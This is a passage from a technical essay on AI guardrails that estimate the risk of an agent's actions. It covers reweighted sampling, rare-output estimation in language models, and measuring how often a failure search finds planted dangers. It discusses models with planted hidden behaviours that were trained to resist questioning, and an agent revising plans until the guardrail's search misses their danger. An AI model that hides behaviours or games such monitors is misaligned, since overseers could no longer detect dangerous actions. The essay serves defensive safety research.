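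$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{P(z_i)}{Q(z_i)}\,h(z_i)$$

A case that the guided sampler draws 80 times too often counts one eightieth as much.

| Theory | Posterior | Share of guided draws | Harm probability | Value of one draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: nothing uses the folder | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| B: a reporting program reads it | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.018 |
| C: the payroll system needs it | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.01125 |

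The average value is 0.0117, the same as the exact posterior average. Any single guided draw gives a value between 0.009 and 0.018. Ordinary sampling would need about 1,650 draws from the posterior to be as accurate as one guided draw.

As with any reweighting, the correction fails if the guided sampler never draws an important failure, and it is unreliable if the sampler very rarely draws one. If theory C came up once in 10,000 guided draws, each appearance would have a value of 90, but a sample of 1,000 draws would usually miss it and give an estimate of roughly 0.0027.

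A simulator can supply the probability of each outcome, but the guardrail can't calculate a theory's exact posterior weight. It can calculate only that C has one ninetieth of A's weight. If unknown theories held half the posterior, C's weight would be 0.005, and the lower bound from finding C would fall from 0.009 to 0.0045. The bound therefore requires a limit on how much weight unknown theories hold, though a rough limit is enough.

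In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested both the search and the reweighting. One of their agents kept a simulated humanoid standing, and in the median case the humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would have needed over 300,000 episodes, more than the agent's entire training, for a 95 percent chance of seeing a fall.

The finished agent failed too rarely to provide enough training data, so researchers trained a network to predict failures using records of earlier, weaker versions. They tested the finished agent on the starting positions the network rated most dangerous.

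| Median or typical number of episodes | Random testing | Guided testing |
|---|---|---|
| To find a fall (humanoid) | 110,000 | 33 |
| To find a crash (driving) | 1,000 | 5 |
| To estimate the risk of a fall within a factor of three | 510,000 | 15,000 |
| To estimate the risk of a crash within a factor of three | 11,000 | 750 |

The estimates in the last two rows met that standard 95 percent of the time. Estimating the humanoid's risk took about 450 times as many guided episodes as finding one fall, because the estimate has to cover every kind of failure.

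The method assumes that weak agents fail in similar ways to strong ones. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if the network underestimates the chance of failure from some starting positions, a limited number of tests will often underestimate the overall risk. They point out that networks trained on weaker agents usually overestimate the chance of failure.

Research on self-driving cars shows how a guided sampler can miss an entire kind of failure. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), researchers first trained one model to generate collisions at a crossroads with traffic from four directions. Collisions with cars from the north were much more common, so they dominated the training data and the model missed the others. The researchers then switched to a separate model for each direction. Coverage also depends on the method. *Diffusion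 Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports a score for coverage of the true failures of 0.90 for a diffusion model and 0.48 for the cross-entropy method, an older way of steering samples towards failures.

One safeguard is to keep drawing some cases in the ordinary way, as *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does when it tests language models on benchmarks they almost always pass. If a tenth of the draws are ordinary, no draw can have a weight above ten, which limits how much one rare case can change the estimate. The ordinary draws also have a small chance of finding failures that the search missed.

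### Rare outputs of language models

Some guardrails use a language model to simulate an action's consequences. Each harmful future is then a possible output of that model, perhaps a very rare one. Researchers have several ways to estimate the probability of such outputs.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a random input makes a chosen token a model's top prediction. They used small models with one to four layers. The true probabilities, measured with about 4.3 billion samples, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

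Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that produced the token, did best overall. Another method recorded the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, split each into two parts, and recombined the parts as if they were independent. This turns *n* samples into *n*² artificial ones, so the method can estimate a probability without finding an input that produces the token.

Wu and Hilton give an example in which search fails. If a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled version designed to be impossible to reverse, nobody can find an input that produces a particular hash. But the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A patch that deletes records when it receives a secret password would pose the same problem for a guardrail. A search over inputs would almost certainly miss the password, though inspecting the patch's code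 might reveal the deletion command.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies the same models again. For the rarest tokens, the input searches often found nothing and gave an estimate of zero. Recombining activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probability. Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. A one-in-a-million event might consist of six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous step has happened. After each step, the sampler concentrates on the cases that passed it.

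Which method was best depended on the penalty for underestimates. With roughly equal penalties for both directions, the new method did best on two of the three models and tied on the third. With much larger penalties for underestimates, recombining activations won because of its upward bias. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule is one of this kind. For a true probability *p* and an estimate *q*, the penalty is

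$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1$$

The penalty is 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate and 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate. An estimate of zero has an infinite penalty, which seems right because a guardrail would approve an action based on that estimate.

Other methods work on whole answers from larger models. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) change a model's weights to make a rare output common, then reweight the results to correct for the change. In their most easily checked tests, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion. With 128 samples per estimate on a small model, the 95th-percentile error for these events averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. A guardrail would need a relative margin at least that large.

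Reweighting gets harder as answers get longer because the weights for each token multiply. If the altered model makes each token 10 percent more probable than the original does, it makes a 100-token answer almost 14,000 times more probable. Yang and colleagues also warn that training a model to produce the rare event can make it concentrate on a few easily found versions. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead sample from the original model and keep moving computing power towards unfinished answers that look likely to end in the rare event.

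*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) uses extrapolation as well as reweighting. One model in the paper was trained to compare secret codes without leaking information through how long the comparison takes. It typically had no failures in 2,000 attempts, which gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. The researchers reversed the effect of the training, and went further in the same direction, until failures became common. One batch of 1,024 attempts then contained 124 failures. This was enough to estimate the failure rate and how fast it was changing, and to extrapolate back to the trained model.

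In 37 of 41 tests, the method's estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. Reweighting was more accurate when the model wrote short expressions that could fail in only one way. When the model wrote longer functions with several possible mistakes, reweighting was sometimes far off because the altered model didn't always reproduce every mistake.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small set of queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer to any query in a larger set. For each query in the small set, they measured the probability of a harmful answer, even if the model hadn't yet given one. They found that when the highest probability is written as a power of ten, its exponent often shrinks by the same fraction each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, if the highest probability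 is 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, the exponent has shrunk by a third. The forecast is then 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 0.002, for 10,000 queries and about 0.017 for 100,000.

When 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000 attempts to get dangerous information, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual result. Across the main tests of worst-case misuse, this forecasting method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method based on a bell curve.

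A guardrail could use the same idea to forecast the highest harm probability among 100,000 theories from a sample of 1,000. But the forecast is reliable only if the remaining theories follow the trend in the sample. A single unusual danger, such as the payroll dependency, might not affect that trend until the sampler finds it. Jones and colleagues also didn't study users who change their queries in response to the model, so their accuracy figures don't apply to an agent that searches for permitted actions.

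### What an empty search shows

Adaptive stress testing found no failure in the other 82 two-aircraft encounters. Lee and colleagues say that there may have been no reachable failure or the search may have missed one. The result sets no upper limit on the risk unless we know how often the search finds a failure when one exists.

Call this detection rate *s*, and let π be the probability before the search that the action has a hidden danger. If the search finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the danger is still there:

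$$P(\text{danger} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)}$$

With π at 10 percent, the results are as follows.

| Detection rate | Probability of a danger after an empty search |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.11% |

If the danger causes harm half the time, as in the patch's backup theory, finding nothing in a search with a 90 percent detection rate still leaves a risk of about 0.0055, which is more than five times the patch's threshold.

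A search's detection rate can be zero for some failures. Uesato and colleagues also tried a search that replayed every starting position from which the humanoid had fallen during training. One fully trained agent could handle all of those positions but still fell from others, so replaying the same positions for longer would never have revealed a fall.

### Measuring the detection rate with planted failures

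Developers can estimate the detection rate by hiding known failures and counting how many the search finds. If it finds all *K* of them, the 95 percent lower limit on the rate is 0.05 to the power of 1/*K*, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. Finding seven out of seven gives a lower limit of 65 percent, and finding 30 out of 30 gives 90 percent.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) started with 13 language models in which other researchers had planted hidden behaviours. It kept only those in which the right prompts triggered the behaviour more than half the time, and clearly more often than in an ordinary model. Seven models passed, and the search worked on all of them.

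Excluding the other six was reasonable, because a behaviour that hardly ever appears may not have been planted successfully. But it also removed the hidden behaviours that were hardest to trigger. If the six had been included and the search had failed on all of them, its success rate would have been 54 percent. A dangerous failure that appears once in 10,000 attempts, even under the right conditions, would be far rarer than the behaviours in the test.

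The 13 models came from *AuditBench* (2026), which trained them to resist direct questions because planted behaviours are too easy to find in models that admit them when asked. *AuditBench* builds on an earlier exercise in which three of four teams found a hidden objective in one model. With only four teams, the 95 percent lower confidence limit on the success rate is about 25 percent. All four teams were looking for the same objective, so the result is weak evidence about whether teams would find other hidden behaviours.

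Developers could test a guardrail by planting hidden dependencies in simulated companies, like those in the calibration tests described earlier, and running the search with the computing power it would have in use. They should report the detection rate for each level of difficulty. Suppose the search finds 95 percent of dependencies that take 10 bits to describe but only 5 percent of those that take 30. If nine in ten of the planted dependencies take 10 bits and the rest take 30, the overall detection rate is 86 percent, even though the search would almost always miss a real dependency that takes 30 bits.

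Another reason planted failures may be easier to find than real ones is that somebody has already thought of them. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) reproduced the AI behaviours that led to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Current alignment tests don't look for most of those behaviours. An automated search produced them only after the researchers had described what to look for.

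Past accidents could provide a fairer test. Developers could recreate the situation before a real accident and check whether the search finds the danger using only the information available at the time. The accident must not be in the search's training data, or the search may just reproduce what happened from that data. Even then, the test covers only dangers that have already caused a recorded accident.

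### Searching while an agent waits

A guardrail can search for harmful outcomes within a theory or for theories that predict harm. Adaptive stress testing suits the first kind of search, because the theory can act as the simulator and supply the probability of each disturbance. If simulating one future takes a tenth of a second, 2,000 runs take a little over three minutes on one processor. Searching ten theories this way would take about half an hour. That delay may be acceptable before deleting a database but not before renaming a file.

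A miss distance is harder to define for servers than for aircraft. One possible measure is the number of backups that survive, which would guide a search towards futures in which backups fail, but not towards futures in which a payroll run needs the folder.

A search over theories has no simulator to guide it step by step, so it would need something like the low-temperature search described earlier.

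Most of the computation can happen in advance. In the driving experiment, Uesato and colleagues trained their failure predictor for five minutes, and then finding a crash took about a minute instead of 2.7 hours. A guardrail could train a similar predictor on common types of action and use it to choose which futures to simulate. But the predictor would be another amortized network, and it would miss some regions of its own.

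Search can't find a harm that the world model leaves out. In the aircraft tests, the simulated sensors had no noise and the pilots always obeyed instructions after a fixed delay, so the search couldn't find a collision caused by a faulty reading or a pilot who ignored the system. Similarly, a server simulator that covers only the company's own network can't show that a customer's software depends on the folder.

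The simulator can also make failures look too likely. Some of the near collisions required a pilot to accelerate suddenly towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues say such cases are even rarer than their model predicts, because real pilots get an earlier traffic warning that the simulator left out. A guardrail that blocked an action whenever it found a failure would therefore block far too many actions. It should multiply each failure's harm by its probability before deciding whether to block the action.

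Search also exploits errors in the guardrail's judgment of harm. Suppose the model that labels futures wrongly calls one harmless future in 10,000 harmful. A sample of 1,000 ordinary futures would contain such a mistake about one time in ten, but a search that rewards the "harmful" label could find one almost every time. Here the optimizer's curse works in the opposite direction and leads to false vetoes. Jones and colleagues also note that optimizing for failures can find behaviours too rare ever to matter, and can miss real failures by searching in the wrong place.

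However, a failure found by the search is much easier for a person to check than a probability averaged over thousands of theories. If the search finds that the payroll system may need the folder, an engineer can look at the payroll settings. This check either confirms the danger or provides evidence against theory C, so the guardrail doesn't have to veto the deletion forever.

### Combining search with pessimistic bounds

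The worst-case rule and failure search make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Approving an action under the worst-case rule requires checking every theory in the credible set, but a search can justify a veto by finding just one theory in the set whose harm probability is above the threshold.

Searching for failures suits a worst-case rule better than an average, because estimating an average requires finding every important failure in roughly the right proportion. This is why Uesato and colleagues needed thousands of episodes to estimate a risk but only dozens to find a failure.

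A search that finds no failures is not enough to justify approval. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from DNV, a company that certifies industrial equipment, describes a three-stage workflow. Testers find the region where failures are likely, concentrate their tests there, and then calculate a statistical limit on the failure probability. A guardrail could do something similar by splitting its simulations. For example, it could draw 3,000 futures by ordinary sampling and use another 3,000 to search for failures. If the ordinary half contains no harm, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.001 on the probability of harm, and the search may still find a failure that the ordinary half missed. Reaching the same limit this way takes at most twice as many simulations as ordinary sampling alone.

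That limit still assumes a fair sampler. To allow for theories the sampler can't reach, the guardrail can add the risk that remains after a search finds nothing. In the patch example, the estimate without the backup theory is 0.00018. Suppose the developers think there is a 10 percent chance of a hidden danger that causes harm half the time. If they know only that the search found all seven planted failures, they can't rule out a detection rate as low as 65 percent. The remaining risk could then be about 0.019, or 19 times the threshold of 0.001. To bring the total below the threshold, they would need a search that had found just over 200 planted failures without a miss.

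The accuracy of this calculation depends on the 10 percent guess and on how closely the planted dangers match real ones. But it gives developers something to measure, whereas the credible set requires them to guess the prior probability of the true theory.

An agent that looks for permitted actions would weaken the result, because it can keep revising a plan until the search misses its danger. Developers would have to measure the detection rate on plans that a capable agent has chosen because their dangers are hard to detect, since a rate measured on randomly planted failures would be too high.
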